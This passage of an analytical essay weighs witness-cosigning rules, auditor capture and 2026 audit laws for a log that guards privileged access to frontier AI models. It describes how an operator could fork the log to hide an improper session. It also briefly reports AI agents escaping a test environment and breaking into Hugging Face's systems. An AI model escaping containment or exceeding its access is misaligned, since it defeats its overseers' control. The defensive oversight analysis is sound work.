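Under a k-of-n signing rule, the log stalls if more than n − k witnesses refuse to sign, because no head can collect k signatures and the gate stays shut.

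| Rule | Captures survived before a split view can pass | Captures survived before an unseen head can pass | Refusals survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3-of-4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7-of-10 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 8-of-15 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

In every row, the split-view and refusal figures add up to the unseen-head figure, because (2k − n − 1) + (n − k) = k − 1. For a fixed group of witnesses, requiring one more signature lets the rule survive two more captures without a split view, but one fewer witness refusing to sign.

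A 1-of-2 rule is worse than any rule in the table because it can fail with no witnesses captured. The operator can show each honest witness a different branch and collect one signature on each, so both branches pass. The same is true of any rule that requires half the signatures or fewer.

### Why redundancy starts at four witnesses

Möller looked for rules that withstand the same number of dishonest witnesses whether they sign both branches or refuse to sign. With n witnesses, the smallest safe number of signatures is 1 + ⌊2n/3⌋, which gives 3 signatures from four witnesses, 5 from seven and 7 from ten. With three witnesses or fewer, every witness must sign, so a single refusal stops the log. Möller concluded that a log needs at least four witnesses to have any redundancy, and the developer has three checkers.

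With four, five or six witnesses, the log can withstand one dishonest witness in both respects. It needs seven to withstand two.

An honest majority isn't enough to prevent a split view either. Möller's example is a 5-of-8 rule with five honest witnesses and three dishonest ones. The operator shows one branch to two honest witnesses and the other to three, and the dishonest witnesses sign both, so the branches get five and six signatures. With six honest witnesses split evenly, each branch gets five. The rule is safe only if at least seven of the eight are honest.

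These figures assume that every honest witness is online. Meiklejohn and colleagues give a formula for the uptime each honest witness needs, which falls as the group grows. If only one witness in eight is captured, a 5-of-8 rule still works when two of the honest ones are down, which corresponds to an uptime of 75 percent. A log with only three checkers has too few to allow this margin, unlike a log with many outside witnesses.

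### One captured checker under a 2-of-3 rule

Suppose the gate accepts signatures from any two of the three checkers, and checker R is captured. All three have cosigned the log's one-entry head, which has root 17, when the executive asks for a session.

1. The operator writes the true entry 2, which hashes to 42, and signs the head "two entries, root 46". It sends this head to A with 42 as the proof. A combines 17 with 42, gets 46, and signs.
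2. R signs the same head. The gate now has two valid cosignatures and opens the session.
3. The operator signs a second head, "two entries, root 97", which covers the harmless record. It sends this one to B with 35 as the proof. B combines 17 with 35, gets 97, and signs.
4. R signs the second head too, although it conflicts with the one R has just signed.

| Head | R | A | B | Valid cosignatures |
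|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two entries, root 46 (the executive's session) | Signed | Signed | Never saw it | 2 |
| Two entries, root 97 (the harmless record) | Signed | Never saw it | Signed | 2 |

Both heads satisfy the rule. B's head has two valid cosignatures and matches the entries B reads. A legislator's assistant who applied the gate's rule to B's head would also accept it.

A and B can still expose the fork by comparing heads. The two heads prove the split and carry conflicting cosignatures from R, so they expose R as well as the developer, although R may claim to have restored an old backup. If A and B exchange heads every hour, they find the fork about an hour after the session opens, whereas the 3-of-3 rule would have prevented it.

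A 2-of-3 signing rule survives the capture of R because R cannot satisfy the gate alone. Whenever the number of captured checkers, f, is smaller than the number of required signatures, k, every head the gate accepts has an honest signature, so at least one honest checker holds a head from the gate's branch. Gossip without cosigning did not guarantee this, and it missed the planned fork in which R, A and B all held the same doctored log. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the operator has to give the true head to A or B, and the two can then detect the fork by comparing heads once. If R and A are both captured, they can sign for the gate without B, and B can again detect the fork only if the gate sends out its own heads.

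The anonymity network Tor has had this weakness and adopted a similar repair. Nine servers, called directory authorities, publish an hourly list of the computers that carry Tor's traffic, and a user's software accepts any list that at least five have signed. By the formula, this rule survives 2×5 − 9 − 1 = 0 captured authorities. Luo, Bhat and colleagues, in *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*, found that a single compromised authority can produce two valid lists if the honest authorities are evenly divided. As a short-term remedy, they built a monitor that fetches the list from every authority after each publication and compares them, which takes about five minutes. Tor's code has included it since August 2023. The lists have to be compared at the time, because Tor's archive of past lists can't show that nobody received a different one.

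### Fifteen witnesses and one shared weakness

A larger group doesn't help if the rule requires only a bare majority. In January 2025, Rasmus Dahlberg suggested an 8-of-15 rule for one of Sigsum's logs. Niels Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and one witness could publish a split view. Seven honest witnesses would sign one branch, the other seven would sign the other, and the compromised witness would sign both, giving each branch eight signatures. So 8-of-15, like 2-of-3, fails if a single witness double-signs.

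Möller still thought the rule was a reasonable place to start. The witnesses were ArmoredWitness devices, and he reasoned that the easiest way to attack them was through their software updates. An attacker who could compromise one device this way could just as easily compromise all fifteen, so f, the number of captured witnesses, would jump from 0 to 15. A stricter rule, such as the 11-of-15 that Möller's formula would require, wouldn't help against this attack.

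Therefore n counts keys, while f depends on who can make those keys sign. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first ready-made policy for production use, which names three witnesses run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. If the parent ordered all three to sign, no rule using only their keys would survive. If one accounting group owned both A and B, or one government could instruct both R and A, the developer's 3-of-3 rule would survive fewer captures than the table suggests. The arithmetic doesn't measure how likely such captures are.

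Dahlberg replied to Möller that he had meant the rule for users who verify signatures, and that monitors given the same policy should behave differently. Likewise, the access log's gate could open with two signatures while every auditor requires all three on each head it reads. B would then notice that root 97 lacked A's signature. The operator would say that A was offline, but B could phone A to check. A convincing excuse might delay that call, so the auditors should agree in advance to call within an hour whenever a signature is missing.

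### A signer who has not read the entry

In the design by Syta and colleagues, witnesses receive the statement itself, such as a new certificate, and can publish it. A witness to the access log receives only a head and a proof, so an honest witness's signature doesn't show that anybody honest knows about the executive's session.

The protection shown in the unseen-head column therefore holds only if the honest signer also reads the entries. Under the 2-of-3 rule with R captured, A signed the true head and is entitled to read entry 2. If A reads it that evening, A finds the session without B's help. If A signs automatically and reads once a quarter, the developer has up to three months before A finds it. The operator chooses which honest checker gets the true branch, so it will pick the one that reads less often or less carefully.

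Witnesses who aren't allowed to read entries reduce the protection further. If w of the n witnesses can't read entries, then in the worst case all w sign the gate's head, and k − w captured readers can supply the remaining signatures. The gate can therefore tolerate at most k − w − 1 captured readers and still be sure that an honest reader has signed. A 3-of-4 rule with one non-reading witness tolerates one captured reader, not the two given in the table.

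The non-reading witness is still useful in that worst case. Suppose R and A are captured and a fourth witness, W, can't read entries. R, A and W sign the true head for the gate, and R, A and B sign the doctored one. W knows nothing about the executive, but W's head and B's head together prove the fork. B can then demand the entries behind W's head, and if the operator refuses, B can take the proof of the fork to court.

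### What a 3-of-3 rule costs

The 3-of-3 rule survives two captured checkers in both columns, the most that any rule can survive with three checkers, but it lets any one checker halt all privileged access.

Ordinary outages would cause most halts. Meiklejohn and colleagues assume 99 percent uptime for witnesses run by established organizations. If R, A and B each reach that figure and their outages are unrelated, a 3-of-3 gate would be shut for about 260 hours a year. A 3-of-4 gate would be shut for about five hours, and a 2-of-3 gate for less than three. The gate needs its witnesses for every session, whereas a software publisher needs them only when it signs a release.

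Outsiders can cause outages too. According to Luo and colleagues, attackers flooded Tor's authorities with traffic in January 2021, and the network was unavailable for several hours because the authorities could not agree on a list. Tor's rule works with four of the nine authorities silent, but an attacker could shut the developer's gate by flooding one office.

A unanimous rule can fail even when nobody acts in bad faith. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society, split the key to its online election among three trustees and needed all three shares to decrypt the result. One trustee irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could recover the tally. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, reproduces the society's announcement, which explains that the rule was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to decide the outcome or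 read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), the society decided to repeat the vote with a 2-of-3 rule, which survives one lost key but lets any two trustees collude.

If B loses its signing key, it can make a new one, but someone must have the authority to add that key to the gate's list. If a change needs signatures from all three old keys, B's lost key blocks its own replacement and the gate stays shut permanently. If R and A can change the list without B, they can also remove B whenever they like, so two captured checkers can defeat the 3-of-3 rule without forging anything. The gate is therefore no more secure than the rule for changing its list. B could instead keep a spare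 key in a bank vault, and the list would accept that key only for naming B's new signing key. This solves the problem of lost keys and leaves the 3-of-3 rule intact, but it doesn't help if B deliberately refuses to sign.

A checker might refuse to sign. A hostile government that controls checker B can't fake evidence that the developer forked the log, but by refusing to sign it can stop every privileged session, including those of the developer's safety team. A regulator could withhold its signature to win an unrelated concession. Refusal is also hard to punish because it looks the same as an outage, whereas a checker that signs two conflicting log heads leaves proof.

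A stalled log is easier to tolerate than a split view. The developer notices a shut gate within minutes and has lawyers and good reason to complain, whereas the people harmed by a split view don't know it exists. This is a reason to require more signatures, up to a point. If the gate is shut for 260 hours a year, the developer's engineers will want a way around it. An overly strict rule can therefore cause omissions from the log, which cosignatures can't reveal.

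### Three ways to soften the veto

The simplest concession is a timeout, where the gate waits, say, four hours for B's signature and then accepts R's and A's. Syta and colleagues' CoSi protocol does something similar. The authority can proceed with any number of witnesses missing, and each relying party decides whether enough witnesses took part.

The developer controls the gate's network connection, so it can cause the timeout. It can send B doctored heads on schedule, which B signs without noticing anything unusual, while the gate waits four hours for B's signature on the true head, which B was never asked to sign. After the wait, the gate offers no more protection than a 2-of-3 rule. A plotter who needs an unfiltered model for two weeks can wait four hours. Syta and colleagues suggest that when a witness is reported missing, the authority should ask other witnesses to try contacting it.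 Here, A would call B before signing any head that leaves B out, learn that B had been signing all day, and compare heads with it. This check fails if both R and A are captured.

Syta and colleagues also consider letting a witness that can't finish checking in time cosign anyway and raise an alarm later if the check fails. They concede that this makes the system "proactive sometimes" and "retroactive sometimes". B can accept late checking for the entries, which take time to read, but not for the consistency proof, which a computer can check in a tiny fraction of a second. B's signature prevents a fork only because B has checked that proof.

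Emergency access is a bigger concession because the session opens at once and the signatures come afterwards. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass". According to the American Medical Association, a user must authenticate again and give a specific reason before opening a restricted record, and compliance or security staff monitor each use. *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass’ Policies in Hospitals* explains that the override also lets staff trained for emergencies see confidential data without a medical reason.

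Exceptions can also become routine. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's patient-record system that relied heavily on such overrides. Staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The logs were so large, and the stated reasons so often uninformative, that auditors could not feasibly check them for misuse. If an access log had few emergency sessions, B could read every one, but B would learn no more from "urgent debugging" than the hospital's auditors learned from its stock reasons.

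The person who declares an emergency may be the one planning misuse. To limit the damage, the gate could still write the entry, store the head and send it to all three checkers before it opens, so that only the cosignatures come late. It could then refuse all ordinary sessions until R, A and B have cosigned a head that includes the emergency entry. If the operator showed the checkers a doctored log in the meantime, no head could match both their log and the gate's, and ordinary work would stop. That wouldn't deter someone who needed only one session, so emergency sessions should not allow anyone to copy the weights, retrain the model or use an unfiltered version. Switching off a misbehaving model shouldn't require the gate.

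The third option is a reserve signer, a fourth party whose signature can replace a missing one. This turns the rule into 3-of-4, the smallest arrangement that meets Möller's test of redundancy. The reserve should sign every head, even when nobody is absent. Otherwise the last head it signed may be months old, and it would accept any fork that started after that date. A reserve doesn't need to read entries, so it doesn't need the vetting that a fourth auditor would. Its independence matters as much as the others', so the developer shouldn't choose it.

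| Arrangement | Captures survived before a split view | Captures survived before an unseen head | Refusals survived | What the gate gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Any one checker can halt access |
| 3-of-3 with a timeout | 0 after the wait | 1 after the wait | 1 | Prevention, whenever the developer can block one checker's connection |
| Emergency sessions | Fails with nobody captured | Fails with nobody captured | 3 | Any outside signature before the session |
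| 3-of-4 with a non-reading reserve | 1 | 2, or 1 if an honest signer must be able to read | 1 | One capture's worth of protection |

The reserve signer gives up the least protection. It covers any single outage and still prevents a split view when one checker is captured. With two captured, the operator can fork the log, but the honest checkers will hold heads from both branches and can find the fork by comparing them. A timeout lets the developer remove a checker of its choice, so it makes sense only if the remaining signers must first reach the missing one by telephone. An emergency route may still be necessary when two offices are down at once, with a limit on how often anyone may use it.

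## How a regulator or auditor can be captured

The math behind signing rules covers only captured checkers that sign whatever the operator sends or refuse to sign. Checkers can also fail in other ways. A regulator under orders to leave the developer alone might sign every head honestly and never report what it reads. An honest auditor might see only what the developer chooses to show.

### Five forms of capture

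| Form of capture | What the checker does | State of the log | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs anything | Cosigns the true head and the doctored one | Forked, if enough others sign too | Two conflicting cosignatures from one key |
| Stays silent | Signs honestly, reads about the executive's session and tells nobody | One true log | The entry itself |
| Refuses to sign | Withholds its cosignature | Stalled, if the gate needs every signature | A gap that looks like an outage |
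| Cannot speak | Finds the session, but a law or contract forbids disclosure | One true log | The entry, and any notes the checker may keep |
| Sees what the operator selects | Checks false material honestly | True or false, and the checker can't tell | A conflict with some outside record, if one exists |

A checker helps the operator fork the log only if it will sign whatever it is given. The developer can get such signatures without corrupting the checker's staff, by stealing the signing key or controlling the device that holds it.

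If R, A and B all sign honestly but have agreed to say nothing, the 3-of-3 rule still prevents a fork. The executive's session remains in a log that all three can read, under heads with dated cosignatures. A new regulator who takes office two years later can find the entry and show that the old regulator cosigned a head that covers it, though by then a plotter may have everything he wanted.

An auditor's refusal to sign mostly hurts the developer, but the developer can also benefit from it. If the developer wants the gate to accept two signatures instead of three, a captured auditor that often claims to be offline gives it a strong argument for the change.

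Even a loyal checker can be barred from speaking. A government order can require secrecy, and so can a confidentiality clause in the developer's audit contract. B could prepare for both by publicly promising to issue its second signature, which attests to the entries themselves, every week. If the attestations stop, outsiders will know that something is wrong even if B isn't allowed to explain. A court might order B to keep attesting, though, and B's lawyers probably couldn't predict how that case would end.

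The operator can also give an honest auditor false material, for example by showing B the log only on a company laptop or by forging the approval behind a genuine entry. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what helps an auditor notice a related trick, in which a developer passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. They trained 1,500 small classifiers to stand in for the audited models and a neural network to tell honest answers from swapped ones. Access to the model's internals, especially its early layers, helped more than extra queries or computing power. Small classifiers are very different from a company's access records, but the result fits the log, where an auditor who gets everything through the operator learns little by getting more of it.

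### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on auditors who depend on the firms they audit comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured emissions and reported to the factory and the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

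Everyone involved thought the system worked badly. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 of them under the old system and put 233 under a new one with four changes:

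1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings without warning the factory. The colleges never audited factories of this class themselves, so they had no fees to win from them.
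4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false reading, a drop of about 80 percent. The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest sites.

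The same firms behaved differently depending on who had hired them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself. An auditor's good reputation therefore doesn't establish its independence from the developer that hires it, since a firm can report truthfully for one client while telling another what it wants to hear.

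The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a factory could undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors their next contract. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

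An access log could borrow most of the design. A public fund could pay A and B a flat fee, and a separate team could re-read a random fifth of the entries. An auditor who deliberately overlooked one improper session would then have a 20 percent chance of being caught, and one who overlooked ten would have an 89 percent chance. If the log is short, A and B can each read every entry and so fully check each other, provided they write down their conclusions before comparing them.

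Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few organizations can judge whether a session with an unfiltered model was justified. If the pool contains only two or three firms and all of them also work for frontier developers, random assignment will always pick an auditor with a financial reason to please a developer.

The repeat measurements worked because pollution can be measured again, whereas sessions can't be repeated. The regulator could still test whether violations go unreported. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the supervisor reports it. With help from one or two people at the developer, R could arrange a session that breaks the rules in a harmless way and see whether A and B object. Since R may itself be captured, the legislature's own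 auditors should be able to run the same test on R.

The factories and auditors also scheduled visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters for the visit and switch them off afterwards. A developer that knows when B will read the log can similarly prepare its explanations, and an unannounced visit prevents this.

### A certified company that failed

Audits have also missed problems with web certificates. The Dutch company DigiNotar issued certificates to websites and to parts of the Dutch government, and outside auditors had certified it under a European standard for certificate issuers. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 fraudulent certificates. One was for Google's sites, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

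DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July, revoked the fraudulent certificates it knew about and did not disclose the breach. Its parent company, Vasco, later said that an outside security audit had concluded at the time that DigiNotar had revoked all the fraudulent certificates. But a fraudulent certificate for Google was still valid, and it was discovered in late August after an Iranian Gmail user reported a browser warning. The security firm Fox-IT then found basic weaknesses, including outdated software on web servers and no antivirus protection on critical servers. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

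Nobody has shown that DigiNotar's auditors took money or gave in to pressure. A careless auditor and a captured one can produce the same clean report, and the people who rely on it can't tell which kind of auditor wrote it. A web user exposed the DigiNotar failure because millions of outsiders were using browsers that could test Google's certificate, but no outsider can test an entry in the developer's access log.

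### The price of an auditor's silence

Economists have worked out what it costs to keep an auditor from taking bribes. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole describes an owner who employs a worker and a supervisor to watch the worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the worker, and can hide it but not forge it. If the evidence would cost the worker money, the worker will pay the supervisor to hide it. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for producing evidence, but the reward has to exceed the largest bribe the worker would pay.

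The model fits a forked log well because an auditor can hide two conflicting heads but cannot forge them. Suppose hiding the executive's session is worth $100 million to the developer. If only B can prove the fork, the reward for reporting it has to exceed $100 million to outbid the developer. If A and B can both prove it, and each would earn the reward by reporting, the developer has to bribe both, so a reward of slightly more than $50 million each is enough. If m people hold the proof, each reward only has to exceed $100 million divided by m.

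This calculation assumes that the developer must pay A and B separately. If one parent company owns both firms, a single payment to the parent buys both, and the reward must rise to $100 million again. The calculation also assumes that the gain from misconduct can be valued in money. No reward a regulator could offer would be large enough if someone expected to take control of a government, so rewards are better suited to ordinary corporate misconduct than to a coup.

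Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée added another auditor in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). Their internal auditor may collude with the manager, while their external auditor never colludes but is more expensive. The owner can send the external auditor only occasionally and still make bribing the internal auditor unprofitable. The repeat measurements in Gujarat were a working version of this idea, at a rate of one in five.

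The weak point is the assumption that the external auditor never colludes, since the developer might capture B as easily as A. Higher pay alone doesn't solve this. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely. They also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

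### Who checks frontier developers in late 2026

None of the laws discussed here appoints anyone to check an access log. The closest arrangements are audits of developers' safety practices, and in most of these the developer hires the auditor, just as Gujarat's factories hired theirs.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state |
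| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may pay | Left open |
| California AB 1405, registration from 2029 | Left open | The audited company may pay | The audited company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Each company | Left open | A committee of the company's board |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

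That rule stops a developer from buying a particular finding, but the developer still chooses next year's auditor. An audit firm that wants to keep the contract has the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had. The audit provisions also don't limit how many years one firm may serve. Gujarat had a three-year limit, and its auditors still filed false readings.

California's governor approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organizations may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature on changes in its funding, and the agency must have a procedure for suspending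 one over conflicts of interest. No developer has to hire one. In its analysis of an earlier version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifying body itself.

Under the companion law, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the audited company, had a material part in the audited matter in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start work at the developer the week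 after signing the report.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company commits to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of the company's own board receives the reports. The accord doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and the companies will develop the standards together, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

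Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules. Her objection is still reasonable, because a company under the accord can choose its auditor, negotiate the scope of the audit and change firms after a bad report.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the accord asks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who come from outside organizations and work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Goyal and colleagues describe a range from a small number of embedded evaluators with significant access to a large body of auditors with more independence and less access.

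An embedded evaluator could read the access log every day and find an improper session without waiting for a quarterly visit. But the evaluator would work on the developer's premises, probably on its computers, among colleagues whose plans depend on a good report. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can outweigh such ties, although those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory.

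Government checkers can be captured too, and in Illinois the state would have little information to work with. The emergency-management agency and the attorney general receive a redacted audit report, and if they ask for the report itself, the developer may still redact it. The law requires developers to report unauthorized access to model weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so an executive's improper session that hurt nobody would not have to be reported. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so an Illinois auditor has little reason to examine a federal agency's sessions.

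### What an auditor may publish

B can prove a fork to anyone, but only if it is allowed to show the proof. Under the Illinois law, the auditor writes the report, and the developer must post a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer may remove anything necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

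The auditor gets to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. In return, the developer may require on-site review and confidentiality, and may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". Those restrictions make sense for log entries, but a developer could also try to apply them to tree heads, which B has to take off-site to compare.

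Other parts of the Act could help B. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its own safety framework. If the developer promised in that framework to keep an access log with outside checkers, showing them a doctored log might break this rule. The rule doesn't apply to statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the developer might avoid liability by blaming a faulty backup.

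California's AB 1405 sends the audit report to the audited company and doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's evidence and access. The auditor must also keep its supporting documents for ten years, so a later investigator could find out what a silent auditor knew. An audit firm may not stop employees from telling the state that the firm is breaking the auditing rules, and may not punish those who do. This would protect an employee of A who saw that A had hidden the executive's session, but the protection covers misconduct by the audit firm and doesn't mention misconduct by the developer.

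OpenAI has already helped set the terms of an outside review of its own agents. In July 2026, the agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

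METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models in its investigation of the incident, according to the California State Senate's *In The News* page. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model METR used belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The company under investigation thus supplied the premises, the tools and the final edit, though this does not show that the findings were wrong.

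Developers have legitimate reasons to want the power to delete any non-public fact from an investigator's report. The report could expose a security hole before the developer has fixed it, or reveal trade secrets or employees' personal information. Auditors can answer that this power would also let a developer delete a finding of hidden misconduct, because such a finding is always non-public at first.

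For an access log, the two sides can settle much of this in advance because the proof of a fork contains no entries. The audit contract could let the developer keep control of entries but give every checker an unconditional right to keep and publish tree heads, cosignatures and the hashes that link them. Each checker should also be free to say publicly whether it has received every entry it asked for. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a statement such as "B has not received entry 2", but it would alert a legislator.

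A right to publish won't help if B expects to lose its income by using it. The contract should run for a fixed term, perhaps three years, and B should be paid in advance from a fund whose payments the developer can't stop. Ending the contract early would need the consent of someone other than the developer and R.

### How much a shared cause matters

Nobody has measured how likely AI auditors are to be captured, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose each auditor has a 10 percent chance of being willing to sign anything, and that the capture of one doesn't make the capture of another more likely.

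Under a 3-of-4 rule, the operator needs at least two captured checkers to get two views past the gate. If each checker independently has a 10 percent chance of being captured, the chance that none is captured is 0.9⁴, or 65.6 percent. The chance that exactly one is captured is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2 percent. That leaves a 5.2 percent chance that two or more are captured.

If there is also a 5 percent chance that a single cause, such as a government order or a common owner, captures every checker at once, the independent risks still apply in the other 95 percent of cases. The total risk for 3-of-4 is then 5 percent plus 95 percent of 5.2 percent, or about 10 percent.

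| Rule | Captures that make two views possible | Independent risks only | With a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 or more | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 3-of-4 | 2 or more | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| 7-of-10 | 4 or more | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| 3-of-3 | All 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

A fork may not stay hidden, because honest checkers can still compare heads. Under 2-of-3, the chance that captured checkers can open the gate without any honest signature is lower, at 2.8 percent with independent risks and 7.7 percent with the shared cause. Under 3-of-3, the figures match the table because the operator needs all three checkers in either case.

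If the risks are independent, the 3-of-3 rule is about 270 times safer than the 2-of-3 rule. The shared cause reduces that advantage to a factor of six. No signing rule can bring the total risk below 5 percent, because the shared cause captures the whole group, whatever its size. A 14-of-20 rule would reduce the independent risk to 0.04 percent, but the total would still be 5.04 percent.

Better checkers don't lower this floor either. If each checker's own risk fell from 10 to 5 percent, the total for the 3-of-3 rule would fall only from 5.1 to 5.0 percent. Halving the shared risk instead would cut it to 2.6 percent. When the developer pays every checker, or one government can instruct them all, spending money on making them independent of each other will reduce the total more than spending it on extra auditors or stricter vetting.

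The example treats capture as random, but a developer will look for the easiest route. It would have little reason to bribe three organizations if it could pressure their common owner. A shared cause is therefore likely to matter more in practice than a fixed 5 percent suggests.

Removing one checker from the shared cause of capture helps a great deal if the gate requires that checker's signature. Suppose the shared cause is the developer's payments to A and B, while the legislature funds R directly, so that R has only its own 10 percent risk of capture. Under the 3-of-3 rule, the operator also needs R's signature, and the chance of two views falls from 5.1 to 0.6 percent. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the chance does not change, because A and B can open the gate by themselves. Similarly, if the shared cause is a government that can order R, A and B to sign, the gate must require at least one signature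 from someone that government cannot order to sign.

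## Adding witnesses without opening the entries

Premise 2 of the case against split-view defenses is that an access log will have only a few checkers. Auditors will be few because they have to read confidential entries, but witnesses see only heads and hashes, so there can be many more of them. A university, a newspaper or a rival developer could cosign the log without learning who opened the executive's session or why.

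### Outside witnesses for a private log

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual's draft and not an agreed standard, sets out rules for a log that never leaves the company that runs it. The company keeps the entries and sends outside witnesses only its signed heads, each of which includes the size and hashes of the previous head. A witness checks that this previous head is the last one it accepted, verifies the consistency proof and countersigns the new head.

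If the earlier head doesn't match, Mih requires the witness to refuse and to treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. C2SP's witness protocol instead lets the operator try again with another proof. Mih's rule would cause false alarms if a witness missed a head during an outage, so the operator would have to resend missed heads in order.

Two of Mih's other rules would suit the developer's log. The operator must declare the longest interval it will allow between heads, so that a missing head is noticeable. It must also name its witnesses, and any it runs itself don't count. Mih also warns that a service that only records when it received a head does not prove continuity. Such a service would stamp both root 46 and root 97 for the same two-entry log without detecting the conflict.

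Outside witnesses can serve other logs besides the developer's. According to transparency.dev, TrustFabric's first volunteer network followed the logs of Go, Sigstore, Sigsum and Android, among others, and its witnesses didn't need to understand what those logs recorded. To add an access log, each witness would add one name and one public key to its list. This would take negligible computation, and the developer's main effort would be persuading independent organizations to take part.

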